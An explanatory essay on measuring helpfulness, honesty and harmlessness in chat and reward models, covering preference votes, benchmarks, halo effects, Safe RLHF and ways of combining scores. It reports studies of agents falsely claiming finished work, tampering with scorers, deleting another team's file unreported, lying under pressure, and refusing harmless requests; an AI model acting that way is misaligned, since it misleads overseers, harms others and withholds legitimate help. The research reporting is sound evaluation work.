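Three chat models reply to a user who writes, "I've felt fine for a month, so my blood pressure must be cured and I can stop the tablets. Please tell me I'm right, I'm so tired of worrying." The user's belief is mistaken, because high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms.

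The reassuring answer congratulates the user, calls a month without symptoms a great sign and agrees that they can stop. It feels the most helpful because it gives the user what they asked for.

The frank answer says the user is wrong and explains why. It adds that some people do come off their tablets, usually after losing weight or eating less salt, by lowering the dose in steps while their blood pressure is monitored. This is the most honest and informative answer, but a user determined to stop might treat it as instructions and follow them without a doctor.

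In the cautious answer, the assistant says it can't advise on stopping prescribed medicine and tells the user to keep taking the tablets until they have spoken to a doctor or pharmacist. This answer is the least likely to cause harm, but it avoids the question, so the user still believes that feeling fine means being cured.

| Measure | Reassuring answer | Frank answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
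| The user's vote | Probably wins | Might win if the user already has doubts | Probably loses |
| A factuality item | Wrong | Right | Right, because it makes no false claim |
| A safety item, if its builders want models to decline such requests | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The predictions about the vote are guesses based on the studies above, and a particular user might well appreciate a frank answer. Whichever answer wins, the vote doesn't record why the user chose it. A vote for the reassuring answer looks the same in the data as a vote for a better explanation of photosynthesis, and a reward model trained on both will learn from both.

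The two benchmark items also obscure differences between answers. The factuality item treats the frank and cautious answers as equally good, although only one of them corrects the user's mistake. *RewardBench 2* could not include both in the same factuality item, because only one answer can be right. The safety item groups a frank answer with one that could put the user in hospital.

A better reply would acknowledge the worry, say plainly that feeling fine doesn't show that the user's blood pressure is normal, and ask them to keep taking the tablets until they have talked to a doctor. None of the three measures clearly rewards a reward model for preferring this reply. Voters may still choose a reassuring reply, an evasive one can pass the factuality item, and the safety item may penalise any reply that discusses the medicine. Rating each quality separately might identify the better reply,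 if raters can keep the qualities apart.

### What votes capture and labels miss

Most questions people ask have no answer that a program or an expert could verify. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that most questions in the conversations it examined were about things like recipes, places to visit, feelings, politics or morals, and only 12 of 50 involved factual claims. Users can judge better than any expert whether a suggestion suits them. Even in mathematics, two correct solutions get the same correctness label, although a struggling pupil may be able to follow only one of them.

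Voters also seem to reward accuracy when they need it for their work. In Jung and colleagues' data, no Claude model ranked in Arena's top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five for processing and analysing data. The team used a language model to generate possible reasons why voters preferred those answers, and the reasons included correctness and precision. These explanations are weak evidence of the voters' real motives, but they are consistent with the change in rank.

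Labels from experts reflect the values of the people who wrote the criteria. *SAFER* (2025) reproduces two pairs from preference data that show how uneven these labels can be. In one, the preferred answer gives tips for backstabbing an enemy in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected answer refuses because this is not a "positive activity to encourage". In the other, the preferred answer declines to write a comic character with offensive traits and a French accent. Many people would agree with the first label but argue about the second.

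Some disputed questions have no neutral label. Jung and colleagues found 81 decided battles on contested political or historical questions in which one answer took a side and the other set out several views. The answer that took a side won 54%, which is too close to half to show that voters prefer either kind. A benchmark's builders would have to decide which kind to mark as right. Malik and colleagues tried to keep their safety items conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do, which reduces the problem by leaving out some of the hardest cases.

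The *Dark Souls* refusal deserved to lose, and so did many of the refusals in Pasch's data. Voters were somewhat more forgiving when there was a good reason to refuse. Excluding ties, refusals won about one vote in five when the moderation tool had flagged the prompt, and about one in nine when it had not. Even when the tool classed the request as illicit, refusals won only about three in ten, so needless refusals explain only part of the penalty.

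Better wording can recover some of these votes. Pasch found that ethical refusals won more often when they were longer and engaged with the user's request. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. People who vote against a curt refusal may therefore be objecting to how it was worded as much as to the decision to refuse.

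A safety benchmark should penalise needless refusals as well as dangerous compliance. The original *RewardBench* included both requests that a model should refuse and requests that only sound dangerous. In *RewardBench 2*, each safety item has one answer that refuses and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get full marks for safety. The problem would show up only in its scores elsewhere or in the votes of annoyed users.

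## Whether helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can be measured separately

A vote combines everything a person likes or dislikes about an answer. Scoring helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately helps only if the scores measure different things. If raters give high marks for honesty to whichever answer they found most useful, three scores contain little more information than one.

### The three aims

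Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic defined the three aims in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A helpful assistant clearly tries to do what the user asks, doesn't waste their time, and asks for any details it needs. An honest assistant gives accurate information, shows how uncertain it is, and doesn't mislead people about itself. A harmless assistant isn't offensive or discriminatory and declines to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that these definitions are partly subjective and that the aims can conflict.

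A year later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured one of these conflicts in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected the HH-RLHF dataset in two separate halves. For one half, people asked a chat model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the other, people tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other.

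A score below chance means the reward model learned the opposite of what the other half of the data required. For example, the helpfulness half mostly rewards doing what the user asks, which is the wrong choice when someone asks how to steal a car. But the two aims are not opposite ends of one scale, since reward models trained on both halves learned to favour useful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. They could learn both because the prompt usually shows which preference applies.

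### Honesty and accuracy

The 2021 definition of honesty includes getting the facts right, but in a narrower sense honesty means saying what one believes. A pupil who says Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but wrong if she believes it, and dishonest if she knows it is Canberra but says Sydney to agree with a friend. A test that only checks facts, like the Factuality domain of *RewardBench 2*, would mark her answer wrong in both cases, so its score couldn't be used to distinguish dishonesty from error.

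*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It treats a model's answer to a neutral question, when the model has no reason to lie, as the model's belief. Another prompt then pressures the model to lie, for instance by having it write on behalf of someone who would benefit from a false claim. The model counts as lying if its statement contradicts its belief, and as accurate if its belief matches the truth. Larger models tended to be more accurate but not more honest.

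The method works only if a model's neutral answer is a good guide to what it believes. A model that told the same lie under both conditions would pass as honest. A model that writes in a company's voice might be following instructions, as an actor does, and people disagree about whether that is lying.

### Halo effects and discriminant validity

The cheapest way to score several qualities is to ask the same rater about each of them, but the rater's general impression of an answer can then influence the rating of each quality. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be plausible.

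Scores for different qualities have discriminant validity if they differ when the qualities do. Suppose an assistant writes an excellent plan for a weekend in Lisbon and adds that it has phoned the hotel, which it cannot do. The response deserves a high score for helpfulness and a low one for honesty. A rater strongly influenced by the halo effect would let the quality of the plan raise the honesty score and would rate both high.

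A high correlation between two scores doesn't prove a halo effect. Tall people tend to be heavier, but height and weight are still different things. Similarly, good training could easily make a chat model both more helpful and more honest.

### What 23,404 people could tell apart

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used this method on a large scale in the HUMAINE study. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chat models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. The participant then picked one model or declared a tie on each of five questions, which covered task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation, "trust, ethics and safety", and the overall winner.

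Participants declared a tie on the overall winner in 10% of comparisons, but on trust, ethics and safety in 65%. The share of ties on communication style was between 17% and 20% in every age group. The share on task performance rose from 32% among people aged 18 to 34 to 39% among those aged 55 and over.

Participants did not always copy their overall verdict into every answer, which would have been a complete halo effect. In at least 55% of comparisons, they named an overall winner but called trust, ethics and safety a tie. They may still have copied their verdict in the 35% where they named a winner in that category, but the published averages don't show how often that winner was also their overall favourite.

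Some models ranked differently depending on the question. Grok-3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for both style and adapting to the conversation. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second for adapting and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Many of the lower-ranked models had overlapping scores, so part of this variation is probably due to chance.

Ranks also depended on who was judging. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in Britain it dropped from second to tenth. The groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain why age mattered most. So even a score for one quality averages over people who may want different things.

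An earlier pilot gives stronger evidence that people struggle to separate qualities. Its 514 American participants did six everyday tasks, each with a different chat model, and rated the models on 30 scales. Petrova and colleagues tested whether the ratings fitted a theory with five underlying qualities. The estimated correlation between two of them, task effectiveness and reasoning, was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so an estimate this high means the ratings contained no sign of two separate qualities.

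Trust and safety was somewhat more distinct in the pilot, though it still rose and fell with general performance. The questionnaire had no separate scale for honesty, which it combined with empathy and fairness.

### What a tie on safety can mean

Two models may tie on trust, ethics and safety because they are equally good, because the participant couldn't see how they differ, or because the conversation never touched on anything that would reveal a difference. Petrova and colleagues consider all three explanations but put most weight on the last.

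The conversations support that reading for safety. Participants sought information in 71.5% of them, and sport, technology and cooking were among the most common topics. Two models can look identical when answering a cooking question even if they would respond very differently to a request for a fake invoice.

The same explanation is less convincing for trust, because any factual answer can be wrong. Health was the most common topic, at 12.9% of conversations. Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss factual errors, especially in assertive prose, so some of the ties on health questions probably hide differences in accuracy.

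The wording of the question may have produced more ties because it covers reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety at once. A participant who finds model A more reliable and model B safer has no good option except a tie.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the same models prompts that call for a decision about safety, then having both participants and experts compare the answers. If ties became rare, the original conversations seldom tested safety. If participants still declared ties where experts found differences, users can't see the differences. If the experts found none either, the models are equally safe on those prompts.

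The ties also make the ranking on trust, ethics and safety less precise. Each model took part in about 1,700 comparisons, but only about 600 produced a winner on that question.

### Four scores from an AI judge

Language models that act as judges may also show a halo effect. The developers of Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss public institutions, had the language model Qwen3-235B rate answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely the four scores agreed on 60,829 prompts, with answers from a pool of 30 models.

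Some agreement is unavoidable, because an easy prompt raises all four scores and so does a strong model. The team removed both effects by calculating, for each aspect,

adjusted score = score − prompt's average − model's average + overall average

Suppose an answer scores 4.5 for honesty, answers to the same prompt average 3.5, the model's answers average 4.0, and all answers average 3.2. The adjusted score is 4.5 − 3.5 − 4.0 + 3.2 = 0.2, so the answer is slightly more honest than expected from that model on that prompt.

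The correlations between aspects ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 before the adjustment and still ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 after it, with 0.71 between helpfulness and honesty. Xu and colleagues conclude that scoring a single aspect is a safe simplification. They use helpfulness alone to judge answers in online DPO, a version of DPO that trains on answers the policy has just generated.

That simplification may lose more than they suggest. If the adjusted scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.71 means that in about one pair of answers in four, the answer with the higher helpfulness score has the lower honesty score. The adjusted correlation is the relevant one for online DPO, which compares answers from the same model to the same prompt.

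The four scores also differ on benchmarks, even though their averages on *RewardBench 2* are almost identical. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B picked the right answer when it judged by each aspect.

| Test | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, average | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| *RewardBench 2*, Focus | 87.5% | 79.2% | 86.9% | 76.2% |
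| *RewardBench 2*, Ties | 76.0% | 78.1% | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| RM-Bench, hardest setting | 67.9% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 80.4% |

Judging by truthfulness instead of helpfulness raised accuracy by more than 12 points in the hardest setting of RM-Bench, where the correct answer is the plainer one. Length and formatting therefore seem to influence the helpfulness score more than the truthfulness score. Xu and colleagues passed over truthfulness as the least representative aspect because it correlated least with the others. But the low correlation could equally be a reason to keep it, since it adds the most information the other scores lack.

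### One quality or one judge's halo

The correlations between the aspects don't show whether good answers tend to be good in every way or whether the judge bases every score on one general impression. The judge's instructions guarantee some overlap, because the rubrics for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness all reward correct information. A single factual error can therefore lower all three scores even if the judge assesses each aspect separately.

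The honesty rubric also mixes honesty with accuracy. A correct, confident answer gets 5, while "I don't know" gets 3 even if the model doesn't know the answer. A confident falsehood gets 1 whether the model is mistaken or lying.

Rating each aspect separately is not enough to make the ratings independent. For another set of 6.2 million answers, Apertus's developers sent the judge a separate request for each aspect, without its other scores. The correlations were even higher, between 0.84 and 0.92. They partly reflect easy prompts and strong models, so they don't prove a halo effect either.

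The four aspects don't include harmlessness, so the results can't show whether the judge would distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness on dangerous requests, where Bai and colleagues found the sharpest conflict between the two.

### Looking inside reward models

A reward model usually outputs a single number, but it may still represent several qualities internally. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench to test this. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. Huo and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict from this list whether an answer was, for example, harmful. If the classifier succeeds on new answers, the list must contain information about harm.

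No reward model ranked high on all six qualities tested, which were harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the version of the test with two labels per quality, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 90.9% for harmlessness but only 69.9% for coherence, while RM-Gemma-2B reached 74.5% for correctness but 54.5% for harmlessness.

The 54.5% probably means that the classifier gave every answer the same label. Some of the high figures may have the same cause. Five of the 16 models in the main results scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which a classifier would get by always choosing the more common label if about nine in ten answers had that label.

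A successful classifier doesn't show that the reward model uses the information to calculate its score. Huo and colleagues therefore trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, starting from two language models, and used each reward model to train a policy with PPO. For every quality, the classifier's accuracy correlated at more than 0.8 with how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's on that quality.

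This evidence may not show that the six qualities can be measured separately, because reward models trained on more data may be better on all six. If so, accuracy on harmlessness would predict gains in coherence just as well as it predicts gains in harmlessness. To establish discriminant validity, Huo and colleagues would need to show that accuracy on each quality predicts gains in that quality better than gains in the other five.

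### Giving each quality its own test

Researchers can write separate prompts for each quality and check the answers in different ways, instead of asking one rater for several scores. This reduces the risk of a halo effect because nobody rates the same answer on more than one quality. It also avoids most of HUMAINE's problem with ties, since every prompt in a safety test calls for a decision about safety.

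One of the clearest checks of honesty is to compare what an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) says it did with what it did. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' final reports with the records of their work. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the files unopened. It didn't tell the user in about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs.

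Agents that made false reports also missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that opened every file. The test doesn't require guessing what the agent believed, but it can't distinguish an agent that lost track of the files from one that lied about them.

Failures look much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, the agent removed a failing test it was supposed to convert, then announced that it had converted all the tests. The two figures don't conflict, because Zhang counted only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, and few real sessions give an agent as good an opportunity to overclaim as a long list of files does.

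Tests of harmlessness also need to cover a model's actions. On 3 December 2026, Arena published its first safety ranking for agents. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave each request five times to each of 15 models with downloadable weights, in an environment cut off from the internet, and an AI judge decided whether the model had helped.

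On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax's model complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five attempts. That figure would have been about 95% if every run had had the same independent 44.2% chance of compliance, so the model must have complied with some requests repeatedly and refused others repeatedly.

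In 29.5% of cases, the model used a tool before refusing. The first step may often have been harmless, such as opening a file, but a test that checks only the final message would count all of these cases as clean refusals.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena launched the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, listing unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion among the failures it counts in real sessions. Unauthorised actions relate most closely to harmlessness, while the other two concern honesty. Deceptive completion seems similar to what Arena had earlier called "bluffing", when an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete.

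The launch note doesn't explain how Arena detects each failure, but Arena has described the method behind its main agent leaderboard. The site assigns a model to each session at random, then searches the session for events such as a user complaint or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Because of the random assignment, a difference between two models' rates can't come from one of them having more demanding users. A call to a missing tool is easy to verify. Detecting deceptive completion requires comparing the agent's claim with the work, and with tens of thousands of sessions, another language model probably makes that comparison.

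Random assignment doesn't help if the signal is badly defined. Arena's original steerability score measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent that made 100 mistakes and fixed 90 would score 90%, while one that made 10 and fixed 8 would score 80%, even though it left 2 mistakes unfixed instead of 10. Arena changed the definition on 30 September so that getting things right the first time also counts.

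Less than two weeks later, Arena revised another signal, which measured how agents recover from failed commands. The old rules had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some errors hidden by other commands. Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge, and many models' positions changed. The Alignment Index could have similar undiscovered problems.

False alarms matter most when the failure is rare. Suppose an agent deceives its user in 2% of sessions, and a detector catches 80% of these but flags 2% of the honest sessions. The detector will flag about 3.6% of all sessions, and more than half of those will be false alarms. Its errors may also favour some models over others, because an agent that reports deleting a file is easier to catch than one that leaves the deletion out of its report.

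### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, using tasks that its own researchers wrote. The tracker has 17 separately scored benchmarks, including ones for resistance to misuse, cheating, sycophancy and dark patterns (ways of manipulating users). The misuse tests measure how often attempts to get help with a chemical or biological weapon succeed. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's published rates were 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns. These percentages are not on a common scale, so dark patterns aren't necessarily this model's worst problem.

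*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

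In that example, deleting the file harmed the other team, and failing to report it was arguably dishonest. A single cheating rate would score an agent that deleted the file and immediately admitted it much like one that hid the damage, so even a separate test can mix qualities a developer wants to distinguish.

The test's 25 scenarios are enough to clearly distinguish Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, from GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, but the difference between Sol and Astra is too small to be good evidence that Astra cheats less. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a scenario was fair or whether the agent could have recognised it as a test.

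Scores from separate tests can still be correlated. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios, with honesty and safety among its six categories. It then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among the scores. A model that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others.

This general factor could be real, since a company that puts more work into alignment may improve many behaviours at once. But an AI judge scored the behaviours, so a halo effect, where a general impression influences the scores for separate behaviours, may have contributed to the factor. The paper's check against human judges gives some protection, but people are also prone to halo effects.

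### Several qualities measured by several methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test whether qualities can be measured separately. Researchers measure each quality by at least two methods and calculate the correlations between all the scores. If the scores are valid, scores for the same quality from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different qualities from the same method.

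Suppose an AI judge rates a large group of chat models for helpfulness and honesty on ordinary conversations. A program then tests the same models on both traits without a judge. It measures helpfulness by checking whether they complete tasks, and honesty by comparing their reports with records of what they did. The invented correlations below show three possible outcomes.

| Scores compared | Separate qualities | Halo | One quality |
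|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: judge and test | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Honesty: judge and test | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Judge: helpfulness and honesty | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Tests: helpfulness and honesty | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Judge's helpfulness and tested honesty | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Judge's honesty and tested helpfulness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

In the "Separate qualities" column, the judge's honesty scores correlate at 0.65 with the honesty test but at only 0.40 with its helpfulness scores. In the "Halo" column, the judge's two scores correlate at 0.80, and its honesty scores predict results on the honesty test no better than its helpfulness scores do. In that case, a developer should ignore the judge's honesty scores and use the test.

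In the "One quality" column, every measure ranks the models much the same. Separate scores would add little when comparing these models, though a future model could still be helpful and dishonest.

HUMAINE's pilot and the Apertus correlations each use one method, so they correspond only to the third row. A high correlation there could reflect either a halo effect or a single underlying quality, and neither study provides the data to distinguish them. The adjusted Apertus correlations also compare individual answers, not whole models, so they could differ from the correlations in such a table even with the same judge.

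The methods must also be truly different. If the same language model rated the conversations and graded the tests, its biases would affect every row, and a halo effect could make helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness look like a single quality. Human ratings and program checks share fewer sources of error, although both can depend on the researchers' choice of prompts.

The experiment needs many models. If the researchers estimated two correlations from separate groups, they would need about 80 models per group to reliably distinguish 0.70 from 0.40. With only 24 models, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models, but its cheating test covers only 20 of them and its weapons tests cover 54.

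Researchers could get a more direct answer by changing one quality at a time. They could take a report in which an agent admits that it opened only 25 of 40 files, change that sentence to claim all 40, and show the judge both versions along with the record of the work. The honesty score should fall sharply, and by more than the score for writing style. To separate helpfulness from harmlessness, they could keep the answer and change the request. Instructions for opening a lock are equally useful to someone shut out of their own flat and to someone who says the flat belongs to a neighbour, so only the harmlessness score should change.

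## How to combine several qualities into one ranking, or decline to

Even valid scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't alone show which chat model is best. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three models.

| Chat model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 85 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
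| C | 82 | 70 | 82 | 78 | 70 |

Model A is the most helpful and the most harmless, but it misleads users most often. Model B is equally helpful, honest and harmless, and model C falls between them on all three qualities. More testing wouldn't settle the choice, because it depends on how much honesty the developer would give up for a more helpful model.

### Five rules and the value judgements behind them

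| Rule | Formula | Result | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × honesty + w₃ × harmlessness, with weights adding up to 1 | A, if the weights are equal | A gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another at a fixed rate |
| Worst score | The lowest of the three scores | B | Only a model's weakest quality matters |
| Thresholds, then helpfulness | The highest helpfulness among models with honesty of at least 70 and harmlessness of at least 80 | C | Nothing makes up for missing a limit, and exceeding it earns nothing |
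| Strict priority | The highest score on the most important quality, with the next quality used only to break ties | B if honesty comes first, otherwise A | The smallest gain in the top quality outweighs any loss in the others |
| Unbeaten models only | Drop a model only if another scores higher on every quality | A, B and C all stay | More of each quality is better |

With equal weights, A ranks above C because it leads by 13 points in helpfulness and 3 in harmlessness, and trails by only 10 in honesty. If honesty gets more weight and the other two qualities share the rest equally, A stays first until honesty counts for 44%. C leads from there to 50%, and B leads above 50%. A company could therefore choose weights that make any of the three the best on average, and advertise it that way.

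The scale of each test matters as much as the weights. Suppose the builders of the helpfulness test double its length by adding easy tasks that all three models complete. The helpfulness scores become 97.5 for A, 88 for B and 91 for C. The averages are now 80.8, 80.0 and 81.0, so C takes first place from A. The new tasks halve the gaps between the helpfulness scores, which has the same effect as halving the weight of helpfulness.

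*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that taking a mean treats all the metrics as the same kind of quantity, which they often aren't. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) adds a model's win rate for helpfulness to its honesty score, subtracts the percentage of unsafe answers, and divides by three. Under this formula, a model's overall score would rise if it won 10 more comparisons in every 100 but also gave 9 more unsafe answers in every 100, an exchange few developers would accept if asked directly.

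The worst-score rule assumes that a 76 for honesty is as good as a 76 for harmlessness. If a stricter test lowered every model's harmlessness score by 20 points, the worst scores would be 60 for A, 56 for B and 62 for C, and C would win instead of B. The order of the averages wouldn't change, because every average would fall by the same amount.

With thresholds, small measurement errors matter when a score is near the limit. On a test with 500 items, a score of 70% has a standard error of about two points. If C's true honesty score is exactly at the limit of 70, it would fall below the limit on about half of repeated tests. No model would then qualify, since A fails on honesty and B on harmlessness. That is a useful result if none of them is good enough to release. But the developer also has to justify the limits, because lowering the honesty limit to 60 would make A the winner.

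Strict priority has a similar problem with noise. Measured scores rarely tie exactly, so if honesty comes first, a lead of a tenth of a point in honesty would decide the ranking. Counting small gaps as ties avoids this but can make the ranking circular. Suppose a developer puts harmlessness first, treats gaps of up to six points as ties, and breaks ties by honesty. B then beats C on honesty, C beats A on honesty, and A beats B on harmlessness by nine points.

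Listing only the models that no other model beats on every quality needs no weights or limits, and stretching a scale doesn't change the list. A fourth model with scores of 75, 58 and 80 would drop off because A is better on every quality. But the list gets long when there are many qualities. If the qualities were unrelated, a given model would have a one in eight chance of beating another on all three, but only about a one in 131,000 chance of beating it on all 17 of Gray Swan's benchmarks.

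### How existing systems combine scores

The unweighted average in *RewardBench 2* can hide the kind of difference that separates A from B. In the results from Malik and colleagues, the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4 both average 76.5, but INF-ORM gets fewer safety items wrong (3.6% compared with 10.5%) and more factuality items wrong (25.9% compared with 17.3%). The worst-score rule wouldn't separate them either, because their lowest score is the same, 41.9 on precise instruction following.

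For ten of the 21 highest-ranked systems in those results, another system scores higher in all six domains. Leaving out those ten would cut the list by about half, but a developer would still have to choose among the other 11.

ArmoRM, a reward model with eight billion parameters, changes the weights to suit the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety matters a great deal for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and very little for a mathematics problem. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings for each answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then reads the prompt and gives each rating a weight. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. The final score is the sum, over all the ratings, of

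weight for this prompt × (rating − λ × verbosity rating)

The team chose λ separately for each rating so that the corrected rating no longer rose with verbosity in a reference dataset.

Suppose three answers had the same scores as A, B and C. For a risky request, weighting harmlessness at 80% and the other two qualities at 10% each would put A first with 83.5. For a medical question, weighting honesty at 60% and the other two at 20% each would put B first with 76, ahead of C with 74.8 and A with 72.

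ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues credit the design as a whole. The comparison can't show how much the changing weights contributed, because ArmoRM also gained the separate ratings and the correction for verbosity.

The network also learned the weights from ten datasets of paired answers, so they reflect what the labellers of those pairs preferred rather than an explicit policy that someone wrote down. Because ArmoRM still adds up the ratings, enough helpfulness can offset dishonesty in an answer's score unless honesty gets nearly all the weight for that prompt.

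### Safe RLHF and a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Their labellers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The team fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness data. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training aims for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost at or below a chosen limit. At each step, the policy learns from

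reward − λ × cost

This resembles a weighted sum, except that λ changes during training, rising while the average cost is above the limit and falling once the policy meets it. The developer therefore chooses how much harm to allow, and training determines how heavily to penalise it.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. On prompts that included many attempts to provoke harm, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. When people compared the models' answers, the trained model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. With those gains, it would be expected to win about 89% of decided comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

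The team also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's judgment, none of them matched Safe RLHF on both qualities. High and low values improved one quality but worsened the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains. In the simplest theory, fixing λ at Safe RLHF's final value would give the same policy. The advantage may therefore come from adjusting λ during training, or the seven values may have missed the best one.

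Judging the qualities separately also made the labels more consistent. Labellers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, while another group, who gave a single overall preference, agreed on only 61.7%.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a single answer can exceed it. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet the limit, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each one will. The costs are also only estimates. The cost model that the team used to compare all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe.

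Later work has concentrated on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related methods, neither of which fits a reward model first, converge on the best policy within the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and requires every policy run during training to stay within the limits, including those tried only to collect feedback.

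Such guarantees cover only the qualities for which a developer sets a limit, and Safe RLHF has no separate limit for honesty. If a developer applied the same rule to the three example models, requiring harmlessness of at least 80 and then choosing the most helpful model that qualified, they would pick A.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Developers who don't trust the scales could use only the order of the models on each quality and give each quality one vote. A then beats both B and C by two votes to one, because it leads on helpfulness and harmlessness. But this method ignores how far apart the models are, so A would win by the same margin even if its honesty score were zero.

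Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings is free of serious defects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the theorem applies to several criteria as well as to several people. With three or more models and at least two qualities, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible set of rankings.
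2. It produces a complete ranking without contradictions.
3. If every quality ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
4. The order of X and Y depends only on how the qualities rank those two models.
5. No single quality always decides the result.

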